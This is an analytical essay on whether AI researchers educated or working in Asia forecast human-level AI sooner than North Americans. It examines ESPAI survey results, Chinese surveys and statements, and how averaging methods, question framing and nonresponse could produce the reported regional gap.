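Katja Grace ran ESPAI a fourth time in 2024. In an FAQ on the survey's methods, posted on the AI Impacts blog on 31 October 2025, she wrote that the results were "coming soon". They don't seem to have come out since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still cites the 2023 survey for AI researchers' views on when HLMI will arrive.

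The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly collects newer forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records. In the spring of 2026, it asked when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this roughly as a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most members would agree before 2100 and, if they do, a middle date of 2050. The institute's summary compares experts with skilled forecasters and the public, but doesn't compare regions.

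*Early Adoption of Generative AI by Global Business Leaders* (2024) reports dates by region, but it surveyed alumni of the business school INSEAD, not AI researchers. Among respondents living in Asia, 31% expected someone to build artificial general intelligence within two to five years. That share was relatively high, though South America's was higher, at 37.5%. The answers differed between regions by more than chance would easily explain, but the test covered all six regions together, so it doesn't show whether Asia differed from North America. The survey also grouped people by where they lived, not where they had studied. It is only a hint that earlier dates in Asia may not be limited to machine-learning researchers.

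Interviews with AI researchers hint at a difference in the other direction. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants familiar with Chinese research communities described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo "don't think it's possible". Several Europeans described similar doubts and contrasted them with Silicon Valley's mindset. The paper calls its evidence on international differences speculative. This evidence doesn't contradict the surveys, because a researcher can expect human-level AI fairly soon and still doubt that an explosion would follow. The remarks are also about opinion inside China, while many of the survey respondents educated in Asia had left.

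Excluding surveys held within a single Asian country, no survey of AI researchers conducted after October 2023 appears to have published timelines by region. The most recent measurement of the gap therefore comes from just after the overall forecast had moved by 13 years in little more than a year.

| Survey | Definition of HLMI | HLMI forecasts | Asia compared with | Result for respondents educated in Asia |
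|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 211 with a known region | North America | 50% date 44 years earlier (30 years against 74) |
| 2019 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | 289 | North America | Timelines about 38% shorter; not significant after Holm's correction |
| 2022 | As in 2016 | 461 | North America | "Significantly sooner"; size not stated |
| 2023 | As in 2016 | 1,714, of which 1,609 with a known region | All other regions combined | 11 years earlier |
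| 2023 | As in 2016 | 1,038 from the two regions | North America | "Significantly sooner"; size not stated |
| 2024 | Results apparently unpublished | – | – | – |

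## What dates do AI researchers working in Asia give?

The conference surveys don't show what dates researchers working in Asia give, because they group people by where they studied, not where they work. The evidence comes instead from single-country surveys, interviews, talks, and a debate among specialists about what Chinese laboratories and officials believe. Nearly all of it concerns China. Graduates of Chinese universities made up just over half of the surveys' Asian group in 2016, and findings about China may not apply to India, Japan, South Korea or Singapore.

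This evidence seems at first to contradict the surveys, in which researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates than others. Prominent people who work in China often give no date for human-level AI, or give a later one than leading American laboratories expect.

### A survey of dates inside China

*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey of people in China, run from 18 May to 14 July 2021. Yi Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the founder of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, where Kang Sun works. Anyone could answer the survey, and their team shared the link through WeChat, China's main messaging app. They also invited 63 distinguished scholars through professional bodies.

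The survey received 1,032 valid responses. About 300 came from people in AI, split almost equally between scholars and people in technical development. The largest group, 38% of respondents, worked in professions outside science and scholarship.

The question on dates, in English translation, was "When do you expect Strong AI to be developed?" Participants could choose a date, up to "after 2120", or answer that it would never happen. The most popular choice was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

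Zeng and Sun's figures don't support their conclusion that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later than experts elsewhere. They added up everyone who chose any date, including "after 2120", and got 89% of all participants and 88% of those in AI. They then compared these totals with the dates for a 90% chance of human-level AI in Toby Walsh's survey, which were 2109 for AI experts and 2118 for roboticists.

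Walsh asked each expert for the year by which human-level AI would have a 90% chance of existing, whereas Zeng and Sun's 89% is the share of participants who chose any date for strong AI. That share doesn't show when they expect it, because it would have been 100% whether every participant had chosen 2030 or "after 2120". Roughly one participant in nine didn't choose a date, presumably because most of these people thought strong AI would never arrive.

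It makes more sense to treat each participant's choice as a best guess and compare it with other experts' 50% dates. Walsh's AI experts gave a median of 2061, eleven years after 2050, the most popular Chinese answer. In 2021, the year 2050 was 29 years away, close to the 28 years that Chinese-educated researchers gave in 2016. But so many people chose "after 2120" that the median Chinese answer could be well past 2050. The survey is therefore poor evidence that researchers in China expected later dates than their foreign colleagues, and not much better evidence that they expected earlier ones.

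The 89% includes everyone who chose 2050. Corvino and Li (2024) made the figure more misleading in *Survey*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, by writing that around 90% of Zeng's participants believed strong AI would appear only after 2120. That would make the participants one of the most sceptical groups anyone has polled. The mistake is understandable, since one of Zeng and Sun's key findings is worded in almost the same way.

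Even when read correctly, the answers to Zeng and Sun's survey are hard to compare with forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Zeng and Sun used "Strong AI" to mean both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, so participants may have dated either one. They described AGI as able to complete every task that humans can, which is close to HLMI but doesn't require the system to be better or cheaper than people. Superintelligence is a higher standard because it means surpassing humans in every aspect of intelligence. Participants also gave a single date with no probability attached, and seven in ten didn't work in AI.

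Views on whether strong AI is possible at all are easier to compare with those in other countries. About 76% of the participants in AI thought it was possible, and 75% of respondents to Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll thought superintelligence was, so the researchers in China don't look unusually confident. Participants in AI and the natural sciences were more likely than humanities scholars to say that strong AI would never arrive.

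The distinguished scholars answered an extra question, about the most advanced animal whose level autonomous AI could reach by 2030. Their answers were cautious:

- 27% expected no autonomous AI by then.
- 21% chose the fruit fly and 16% the rat.
- About 5%, which works out at three people, chose humans.

This group is small, but it resembles a panel of senior Chinese researchers more than the rest of the sample does. Its caution about 2030 doesn't conflict with the conference surveys. The 2016 respondents educated in Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level AI only by around 2046, so most of them would presumably also have picked something well short of human level for 2030.

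The answers Zeng and Sun collected also predate the release of ChatGPT by more than a year. Opinion in China may have changed since then, as it did among ESPAI respondents.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

In a more recent survey, in April 2024, Corvino and Li polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, through online forums that only current students can use. They asked how likely it was that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, but didn't ask for a date. Half the students agreed that it would be, and a third disagreed.

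Corvino and Li compare this with a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which estimated that 67% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely. The 17-point gap is only approximate because the surveys used different answer scales. Still, the students' lower figure is surprising, given the early dates from ESPAI respondents educated in Asia. The Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than those at Peking University and were more doubtful.

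However, the poll covered students of every subject, few of whom will ever publish at a machine-learning conference. Their answers also cannot be turned into a timeline, because a student who is sure that AI will overtake people could expect it in ten years or in two hundred. The poll is still evidence against the idea that educated people in China generally take human-level AI for granted and disagree only about the year.

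### What prominent researchers and laboratory heads have said

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, has given one of the clearest dates. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory that was among the first in China to build large language models. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, his date for AGI has stayed at around 2045 since 2015. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can do, and would be orders of magnitude faster. This description is close to the definition of HLMI, but without the condition about cost. Huang's date is within a year or two of the 50% date for Asian-educated researchers in 2016. Unlike the ESPAI forecasts, it hardly moved after ChatGPT.

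Other researchers in China have been both more and less optimistic about timing. In March 2023 the Fudan University team behind MOSS, an early Chinese rival to ChatGPT, told China Daily that AGI would arrive in "maybe five to 10 years", or between 2028 and 2033. In China Daily's *Zeng Yi talks about potential breakthroughs in scientific AI* (2025), Zeng says that AGI is still far off, despite rapid progress.

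Heads of Chinese companies often talk about AGI but seldom date it. *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 essay in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, collects several of their remarks. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, which states a priority but doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI of the day was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. Eddie Wu of Alibaba made AGI the company's ultimate goal, but described it as performing more than 80% of human capabilities, an easier standard than even the 2019 survey's version of HLMI. By September 2025 Wu was calling AGI "a certainty", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, though he could believe that and still expect it to take decades.

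The fullest statement comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who spoke to investors for four hours in May 2026. An unofficial transcript spread online that July, and Momentum Works, which publishes on business in Asia, translated part of it. Liang has not confirmed the recording. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript either, but it reported that DeepSeek had suspended a new fundraising deal partly because online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him (carried in Fortune, 2026). This suggests at least some of the transcript is genuine.

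In it, investors twice ask Liang when researchers will solve continual learning, meaning a model's ability to go on learning while in use. He gives no date, and says that nobody in the world has found a method that really works. He does give a date for another problem, expecting Chinese companies to have largely dealt with their shortage of high-quality training data within a year. He says general intelligence will follow easily once continual learning is solved, so he expects AGI fairly soon after a breakthrough that he can't date. He expects it to arrive with no "critical point", although progress could speed up as AI helps with AI research.

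A month earlier, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, named the same obstacle but still estimated that AGI would arrive around 2030, according to Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026). He listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and memory as the problems left to solve. He doesn't fully represent North American opinion, because he is a British scientist based in London, though Google owns his company. ChinaTalk's essay says OpenAI and Anthropic hold a similar view, that AI will probably outperform people at essentially all kinds of thinking within years, not decades. Opinion in the United States is divided too, and the essay cites the disagreement between OpenAI's Sam Altman and the AI researcher Yann LeCun over how soon AGI is achievable.

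Chinese and American leaders may give different dates partly because they mean different things by AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, from machines that act in the physical world and learn from the results. Zhang Peng, the head of the Beijing company Z.ai, describes this as building a brain first and then giving it hands and feet. Qian says Americans more often picture software that rapidly improves itself.

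If she is right, a Chinese researcher who says "AGI" may be giving a date for something closer to HLMI, which includes physical work such as surgery and driving. An American who expects AGI in 2030 might give a later date for machines that can also do physical work. Liang doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because he told investors that DeepSeek would eventually move into robotics but put that step after general intelligence.

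### Do Chinese laboratories and officials expect AGI soon?

China specialists have argued for several years about whether China is racing towards AGI, mainly because the case for slowing down in the United States looks weaker if it is. The dispute is mostly about intentions, but each side also uses its evidence to infer what people in China expect.

The evidence has favoured those who doubt that the Chinese government is pursuing human-level AI. In the spring of 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk recounts that the *People's Daily* later explained the phrase in the second sense. When the industry ministry then listed the same goal in a funding round, it grouped it with the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects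 involved data centres with just 1,024 chips, while American companies were by then building clusters of 100,000.

The other side cites later evidence. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. The Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that Beijing is combining its pursuit of AGI with efforts to spread AI through the economy. This is plausible, but if the same spending serves both purposes, it doesn't show how soon officials expect AGI, or whether they expect it at all.

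More recent accounts still describe a Chinese government with priorities other than AGI. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, finds it puzzling that Beijing agrees with Washington about the importance of AI but seems not to care about a race to AGI. The journalist Derek Thompson consulted a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). One of them, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, said that AI is now the technology China's leaders care about most, but that they value it for what it can do for manufacturing, science and other industries. He thinks China's leaders, unlike Americans, don't fit each new development into a story about approaching AGI.

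It is harder to tell when Chinese laboratories expect AGI. In ChinaTalk's debate-style essay, the sceptic argues that Chinese companies would have pooled their chips if they believed AGI was close. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but they were spread across many small ones. The other side replies that American export controls have kept those companies from getting the best chips. Both could be partly right. Outsiders can't easily tell a laboratory that expects AGI in five years but can't buy enough chips from one that expects it in thirty.

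In early 2025 ChinaTalk sided with the sceptic, with more confidence about the government than about companies. The evidence on companies has since shifted. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports that senior figures from Zhipu (now Z.ai), Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu in January 2026. Liang's remarks to investors also left little doubt that DeepSeek is aiming for AGI. Thompson reports that observers have become less sure that China isn't serious about AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told him that Chinese firms take it more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier.

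Someone can be serious about AGI without expecting it soon. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the transcript from August 2026, remarks that Liang "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". It adds that a company that is behind has an interest in hoping the race is far from over. Liang has put much of his fortune into AGI and seems content to work towards it at a measured pace, which would be an odd combination for someone who expected it in 2028.

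### Why the two kinds of evidence can both be right

ChinaTalk counts someone as a believer in near-term AGI if they expect it within years, not decades. Most of the conference authors in ESPAI would not qualify, wherever they studied. In 2023 the 50% date was probably around 2040 for researchers educated in Asia, and later for everyone else. A Chinese researcher who says 2040 is therefore giving an earlier date than the typical conference author, but a later one than Hassabis.

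The regional difference among leaders could be the reverse of the one among survey respondents without any contradiction. The heads of the leading American laboratories expect human-level AI much sooner than the typical American-educated author, who gives some of the latest dates in the surveys. Comparing Huang's forecast with Hassabis's therefore reveals little about how the forecasts of a postdoctoral researcher from Peking University and one from Michigan would differ.

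Public statements, unlike most survey answers, are also made to an audience. Logogram warns that experts in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, but have considerable freedom on subjects where leaders haven't settled on a view. Its author suspects that some experts talk about advanced AI partly to join a global class of farsighted technologists, which would favour bold predictions. Academic opinion may discourage them. Yang (2025), in *ASI*, a report from Fudan University, urges readers to treat superintelligence as an approaching reality, but concedes that this is still a minority view. Company heads in either country have investors to persuade. These pressures don't show that anyone was insincere, but they make public remarks a weak guide to how several hundred less famous researchers would answer a survey.

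If researchers who stay in Asia are more cautious than those who leave, the surveys' Asian group mixes two populations, and its early dates may come mostly from people working abroad. The opposite is just as possible on present evidence. Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University and, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, has no overseas background. The published regional forecasts don't separate researchers like him from those who left, so they can't show which group gives earlier dates.

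## How much of the gap comes from the way answers are combined?

The 44-year gap is the distance between the two groups' averaged curves at the point where each reaches 50%. That distance can be large even when the groups hold fairly similar beliefs. But averaging gives identical dates to groups with identical answers, so researchers educated in Asia and North America must have answered differently in some way. The averaging affects how large that difference looks.

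### Years, ratios and probabilities

Answers to the 2016 survey's questions about jobs show how much the choice of unit matters. Grace and colleagues list regional dates for the full automation of labour and for the four jobs that respondents considered first. The table adds high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the ratio of the two regions' dates.

| Years until the aggregate forecast reaches 50% | Asia | North America | Gap in years | Ratio |
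|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of labour | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 | 1.6 |
| HLMI | 30 | 74 | 44 | 2.5 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The gap between the regions was largest for full automation when measured in years, but largest for HLMI when measured as a ratio. The gaps for surgeons and retail salespeople are almost the same in years, but North Americans gave salespeople twice as long as Asians did and surgeons only about a third longer. Only 97 people answered the question about full automation, so some of the variation between rows is probably due to chance.

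Ratios usually suit distant dates better than differences in years do. Someone who says 100 years would probably not object strongly to 110, whereas 5 years and 15 years are very different forecasts. The 2016 and 2019 regressions use logarithms, which compare dates by ratio. On this scale, a gap of 11 years can be as large as one of 44, because 7.5 and 18.5 years have the same ratio as 30 and 74, about 2.5. The 2023 gap was also 11 years, but the dates were later, at an estimated 17 years for Asia and 28 for everyone else, so their ratio was only about 1.6. However, the 2016 ratio of 2.5 compares Asia with North America alone. Comparing Asia with everyone else in 2016 gives an estimated ratio of about 1.7.

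Ratios are also flawed, because they change as the predicted dates get closer, even if the dates themselves stay the same. If nobody surveyed in 2016 had changed their mind about the calendar year in which HLMI would arrive, then by 2023 the Asian date would have been 23 years away and the North American one 67. The gap would still have been 44 years, but the ratio would have risen from 2.5 to 2.9. Asking what probability each group gives to HLMI by the same year compares their beliefs more directly.

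### How a modest difference in belief becomes a long gap

Imagine that there are only two kinds of researcher. "Early" ones give HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, and "late" ones give it a 50% chance within 150. Each person's probability follows an exponential curve, where m is the number of years until that person's curve reaches 50%:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

In group A, 60% of people are early and 40% are late. In group B, the proportions are reversed. Averaging the probabilities gives these results:

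| | Group A (60% early) | Group B (40% early) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by year 20 | 34% | 25% |
| Chance of HLMI by year 37 | 50% | 38% |
| Chance of HLMI by year 61 | 63% | 50% |
| Year in which the average reaches 50% | about 37 | about 61 |

Group B's headline date for HLMI is 24 years later than group A's, but in year 37 the two groups' probabilities differ by only 12 percentage points. Four fifths of the people in each group could be paired with someone in the other who holds exactly the same view.

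The gap is long because the averaged curves rise slowly. By year 37, the people who give early dates are already fairly confident that HLMI has arrived, and the probabilities of those who give late dates rise slowly, so group B's average takes another 24 years to go from 38% to 50%. If the late date were 40 years instead of 150, the same split would produce a gap of about 4 years.

The real groups in 2016 were further apart than A and B. The same two kinds of people would produce dates of 30 and 74 years if about 72% of the Asian group and 33% of the North American group were early. Their average probabilities in year 30 would then be 50% and 30%. Real researchers don't come in two kinds, so these percentages are only an illustration. But they suggest that the 2016 gap reflects a substantial difference in belief, though a less dramatic one than "44 years" implies.

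### "Never" and other very late answers

AI Impacts describes the aggregate forecast as "basically a mean". It is a mean of probabilities, not dates, which matters when some answers are extreme. Zhang and colleagues list the original 2016 answers of 27 people who received the fixed-probabilities framing and later took part in the 2019 survey. Their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 47 years away, but the mean was 453. For a 90% chance, the median was 97 years and the mean was 11,315. One or two people who give very late dates can raise a mean of dates this much, but they have much less influence on a mean of probabilities, because nobody can give a year a probability below zero.

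Still, the zeros pull the average down. If a tenth of a group thinks HLMI will never arrive, the others must reach almost 56% before the group's average passes 50%. Suppose the others follow an exponential curve that reaches 50% in year 40. The doubters would move the group's date to year 47 if they made up a tenth of the group, and to year 57 if they made up a fifth. Whether they answer "never" or "500 years" makes little difference, since both mean a probability close to zero for the next few decades. This is why, in 2023, Grace and colleagues could enter "never" as 100 million years and find that the exact number didn't affect their results.

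Such doubters could in principle have produced the 2016 gap, but only if there were many of them in North America. Suppose North Americans held the same range of views as Asians, except for some who thought HLMI would never arrive. If the Asian average followed an exponential curve through 50% in year 30, it would reach 82% by year 74. For the North American average to be only 50% that year, about 25 of the 64 North Americans (39%) would have to be doubters.

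Later data suggest that outright disbelief is much rarer than this. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and published summaries of the raw answers. Among the roughly 850 people in the fixed-probabilities half, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years. A single "never", entered as 100 million years, would have pushed that mean above 100,000, so apparently nobody gave that answer. The mean for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, roughly what four answers of "never" would produce. In the fixed-years half, about 85% of people gave HLMI at least a 10% chance within 40 years.

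These figures cover all regions together, and people who thought HLMI would never arrive may have been more likely to skip the question. They are also from 2023, when forecasts were generally earlier. But they make it unlikely that the regional gap in 2023 came mainly from a few people who rejected the idea of HLMI.

### The median-parameters method

Zhang and colleagues had planned to average probabilities in their 2019 survey, as the 2016 team did. They switched to the median-parameters method, which draws one curve from the median shape and the median scale, because they had seen evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts. It is also simpler and less likely to pull the group's probabilities towards the middle.

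The resulting curve need not resemble anyone's forecast, as three invented respondents show:

| | Shape | Scale | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 100 | 69 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 | 17 |
| Chloe | 4 | 20 | 73 |
| Median parameters | 2 | 20 | 34 |

The group's date is 34 years away, although Ana, the middle respondent, said 69. Averaging the three respondents' probabilities gives about 45 years, and all three numbers are defensible summaries of their answers.

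In the real surveys, the choice of method made less difference to the overall 50% date. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the 2016 answers, that date moved from 2061 to 2058. The method had a larger effect on the ends of the curve, moving the 10% date from 2025 to 2032. In their own 2019 data, the two methods gave very similar 50% dates.

This doesn't guarantee that the methods would agree about a regional gap, and medians don't always make a gap smaller. In the example of early and late researchers, the middle person in group A is early and the middle person in group B is late, so medians would put the groups' dates at 20 and 150 years, a gap of 130 years instead of 24. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but when opinion is divided into two camps, a small change in the camps' sizes can move the median from one to the other. Adamczewski found camps like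 these in the 2023 answers about full automation of labour, but not in those about HLMI, so a jump this large is less likely for HLMI.

### Dates beyond the last year in the question

People who received the fixed-years framing never named a date for a 50% chance. If all three of their probabilities were below 50%, the analysts had to extend the fitted curve past the last year asked about, which was year 40 for HLMI.

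For a typical respondent in 2016, the choice of curve made little difference. The median answers were 1%, 10% and 30%, and a gamma curve fitted to them reaches 50% after about 61 years. Two other common curves, the Weibull and the lognormal, give about 58 and 65 years. For a more sceptical respondent who answered 0%, 1% and 5%, the Weibull would give 121 years, the gamma 144 and the lognormal 213. The longest estimate is nearly double the shortest, though all three curves are consistent with the respondent's answers.

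This problem affects the North American date in 2016 more than the Asian one. The Asian average reaches 50% in year 30, which is within the range that respondents considered. The North American average reaches 50% in year 74, more than three decades after the last year in the fixed-years question. The North American date therefore depends more on the assumed shape of the curves and is less reliable. The dates were much closer in 2023, so extrapolation probably contributed less to that year's 11-year gap.

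Adamczewski tested the curve fitting on the 2023 data by replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's three answers, and he also tried several standard alternatives. Some of the gamma curves fit poorly. For example, one gave a 99.98% chance by year 150 where the respondent had said 90%. He estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but replacing the gamma curves barely changed the aggregate forecast. When a gamma curve missed one of a person's answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, it was always the 10% or the 90% answer. That is reassuring for comparisons of 50% dates, though he didn't repeat the test on the 2016 data, where more of the dates lie beyond year 40.

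### Could the framing of the question produce the gap?

Because the surveys assign framings at random, one region could receive many more of the questions that produce early dates only by chance. In groups of 68 and 64, the shares receiving the fixed-probabilities framing would rarely differ by more than about 17 percentage points. Given the size of the framing effect in 2016, a difference that large would change the ratio between the regions by only about 6%, and the regressions adjust for framing.

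Random assignment doesn't rule out that framing affects people from different regions differently. If researchers educated in North America were unusually reluctant to give high probabilities when asked about fixed years, but gave much the same dates as everyone else when asked for a year, most of the gap would come from the fixed-years half of the sample. The published regressions assume that framing has the same effect in every region, and nobody seems to have published regional dates for each framing separately.

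The framing effect shows that researchers hold their dates loosely. In Adamczewski's summary of the 2023 answers, people asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 20 years. People asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. Rewording the question moved the typical date by about 20 years, more than the 11-year gap between Asia and everyone else. The regional gap is better understood as a tendency to give earlier or later answers to the same question than as a disagreement between two firm predictions.

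### What survives a change of method?

Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis that tests the regional gap under different methods and gives confidence intervals. Adamczewski's reanalysis doesn't compare regions. He found that replacing the mean with the median had a large effect on the aggregate curve, lowering it in early years and raising it in later ones, but he has very little confidence that the median is an improvement. His code and the anonymised 2023 responses are public, so someone could calculate the gap under each method if the public file includes respondents' regions. They could also compare the raw 50% answers within the fixed-probabilities half without fitting curves or averaging probabilities.

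For now, the best evidence that averaging didn't create the gap is the 2016 regression. It uses each respondent's own 50% date, so the shape of the averaged curves cannot affect it, and it limits the influence of very distant dates. Its ratio between the two regions is 2.9, slightly more than the 2.5 from the averaged curves, so if anything, averaging seems to have made the proportional gap slightly smaller. The 2019 regression also uses individual dates and supports the same conclusion, but much more weakly.

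The regression still uses fitted curves to estimate 50% dates for people in the fixed-years half, so some doubt about the method remains. But it supports the direction of the gap and, less precisely, its size as a ratio.

The 44-year figure is much less certain. The regression's 95% range for the ratio is 1.9 to 4.3. If the Asian date is held at 30 years, the North American date could be about 57 to 129 years away, a gap of 27 to 99 years.

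## Could the gap come from who answered?

In 2016, about four in five of the researchers who were sent the questionnaire didn't answer it, and no way of combining the answers received can recover what the others would have said. If the people who replied were unrepresentative in different ways in different regions, the survey could show a gap that doesn't exist among conference authors as a whole.

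A researcher's forecast is included in the results only if the researcher publishes at one of the conferences, replies to the invitation, and answers the question about HLMI. Selection can happen at each step. If different sorts of people from Asia and North America publish at the conferences, the gap between authors is real but has a different explanation. If optimists and sceptics reply to the invitation, or skip the HLMI question, at different rates, the gap may be partly or wholly a result of who answered.

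A low number of replies from one region doesn't by itself distort the gap, because each region's date comes only from that region's respondents. If half as many Asian-educated researchers had replied in 2016, but those who did were typical, the Asian date would still have been about 30 years away.

### Who reaches the conferences

Researchers at these conferences who were educated in Asia have more often moved abroad than those educated in North America. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that about one in ten NeurIPS 2019 authors with an American first degree worked outside the United States. Of those with a Chinese first degree, about 56% worked in the United States and 34% in China.

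The figures for Asia as a whole look similar. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 39% of respondents had a first degree from Asia, but only 9% had a doctorate from there and 12% worked there. Even if everyone working in Asia had also studied there, roughly two thirds of the Asian-educated respondents would have worked elsewhere.

Most of the Asian group had therefore passed through a filter that few North Americans faced. Computing graduates in both regions may hold the same range of views, but the Asian graduates who expect the most from AI may be the most willing to move abroad to study it. Asian-educated authors would then give earlier dates than North American ones, even if studying in Asia had changed nobody's mind. This is conjecture, since nobody seems to have asked graduates for their timelines before they decided whether to leave.

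Migration has changed enough since then to allow a rough test. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) reports that 57% of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors worked in China in 2022, and 69% in 2025. Few of them had come back from America. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-educated authors who were at American institutions in 2019 for *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. The share in China rose mainly because younger researchers were staying there.

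The 2023 round of ESPAI went to people who had published in 2022, so its Asian group probably contained many more people who had never left Asia. If only the migrants gave early dates, the gap should have narrowed. In 2016, timelines outside Asia were an estimated 1.7 times as long as Asian ones. As a rough illustration, if migrants fell from two thirds of the Asian group to 43%, and those who stayed gave the same dates as everyone else, that ratio would have fallen to about 1.4 by 2023. The estimate for 2023 is about 1.6.

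This is only weak evidence against migration as the main cause, because the 2016 ratio comes from a small sample, and the migration figures begin in 2019 and cover only China and one conference.

### Who replied

Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias in 2016 by looking up a random sample of 399 authors who hadn't responded. People educated in Asia made up 30.5% of respondents and 34.3% of the non-respondents. For North America, the shares were 25.4% and 22.1%.

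If region had no effect on who replied, a gap in response rates as large as the one between people from Asia and others would still occur by chance about 28% of the time (p = 0.28). With samples of this size, the data fit a response rate for people from Asia anywhere from about ten percentage points lower than that of others to about three points higher, so they don't prove that the two groups replied equally often.

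These shares also give a rough reply rate for each region. If R is the overall reply rate, r the region's share of respondents and n its share of non-respondents, then

regional reply rate = R·r / (R·r + (1 − R)·n)

For Asia in 2016, this is 0.21 × 0.305 / (0.21 × 0.305 + 0.79 × 0.343), or about 19%. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2019 with 446 non-respondents, 43% of whom had studied in Asia. For 2023, Grace and colleagues say only that people in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate.

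| Share of those invited who replied | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Asia | about 19% | about 18% | about 13% |
| North America | about 23% | about 21% | not stated |

Researchers from Asia seem to have been slightly less willing to reply to each survey. Other differences were larger. In 2023, people in industry responded at only 61% of the base rate, women at 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. The 2016 respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, versus 11.1 for non-respondents. These imbalances probably had little effect on the forecasts, because seniority and citations hardly predicted timelines, and women were a small part of both groups.

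Payment may have contributed to the lower reply rate from Asia in 2023. Grace and colleagues offered $50, but warned in the invitation that people in some countries could only have the money donated to charity. They don't name the countries. If several were in Asia, people there had less reason to reply, and those who replied anyway may have been unusually interested in the subject. It is not known whether such people give earlier dates.

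The regional difference in response rates was much larger when Zhang and colleagues wrote again to people who had answered the 2016 survey. Only 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. By the same formula, the response rate was about 13% for people educated in Asia and about 32% for people educated in North America.

The difference was statistically significant even after a correction for multiple comparisons, but not after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics in a regression. The regression is a poor test of the difference because it includes separate terms for China and Asia, and for the United States and North America. The terms in each pair largely duplicate each other, so the effect of any one is hard to detect. Willingness to reply can evidently differ a lot between regions, even if it hardly did in the main surveys.

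### Why similar reply rates are not enough

Even if authors from Asia and North America replied at the same rate, the Asian authors who answered might think differently about HLMI from those who didn't, and nobody measured the non-respondents' opinions. Grace and colleagues say they can rule out a large bias from the characteristics they measured, but not from characteristics they didn't measure.

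The "early" and "late" researchers from the averaging example, whose 50% dates are 20 and 150 years away, show how much this could matter. Suppose the organisers invite 300 authors from each region, and each group has 159 early researchers and 141 late ones, so both groups hold the same mix of views.

| | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Early researchers who reply | 45 of 159 (28%) | 21 of 159 (13%) |
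| Late researchers who reply | 18 of 141 (13%) | 42 of 141 (30%) |
| All replies | 63 of 300 (21%) | 63 of 300 (21%) |
| Early researchers as a share of replies | 71% | 33% |
| 50% date calculated from the replies | about 30 years | about 74 years |
| 50% date if everyone had replied | about 44 years | about 44 years |

The reply rates match, and comparing respondents with non-respondents by region would reveal no problem. Yet the organisers would report the same 44-year gap as in 2016, even though the two groups don't disagree.

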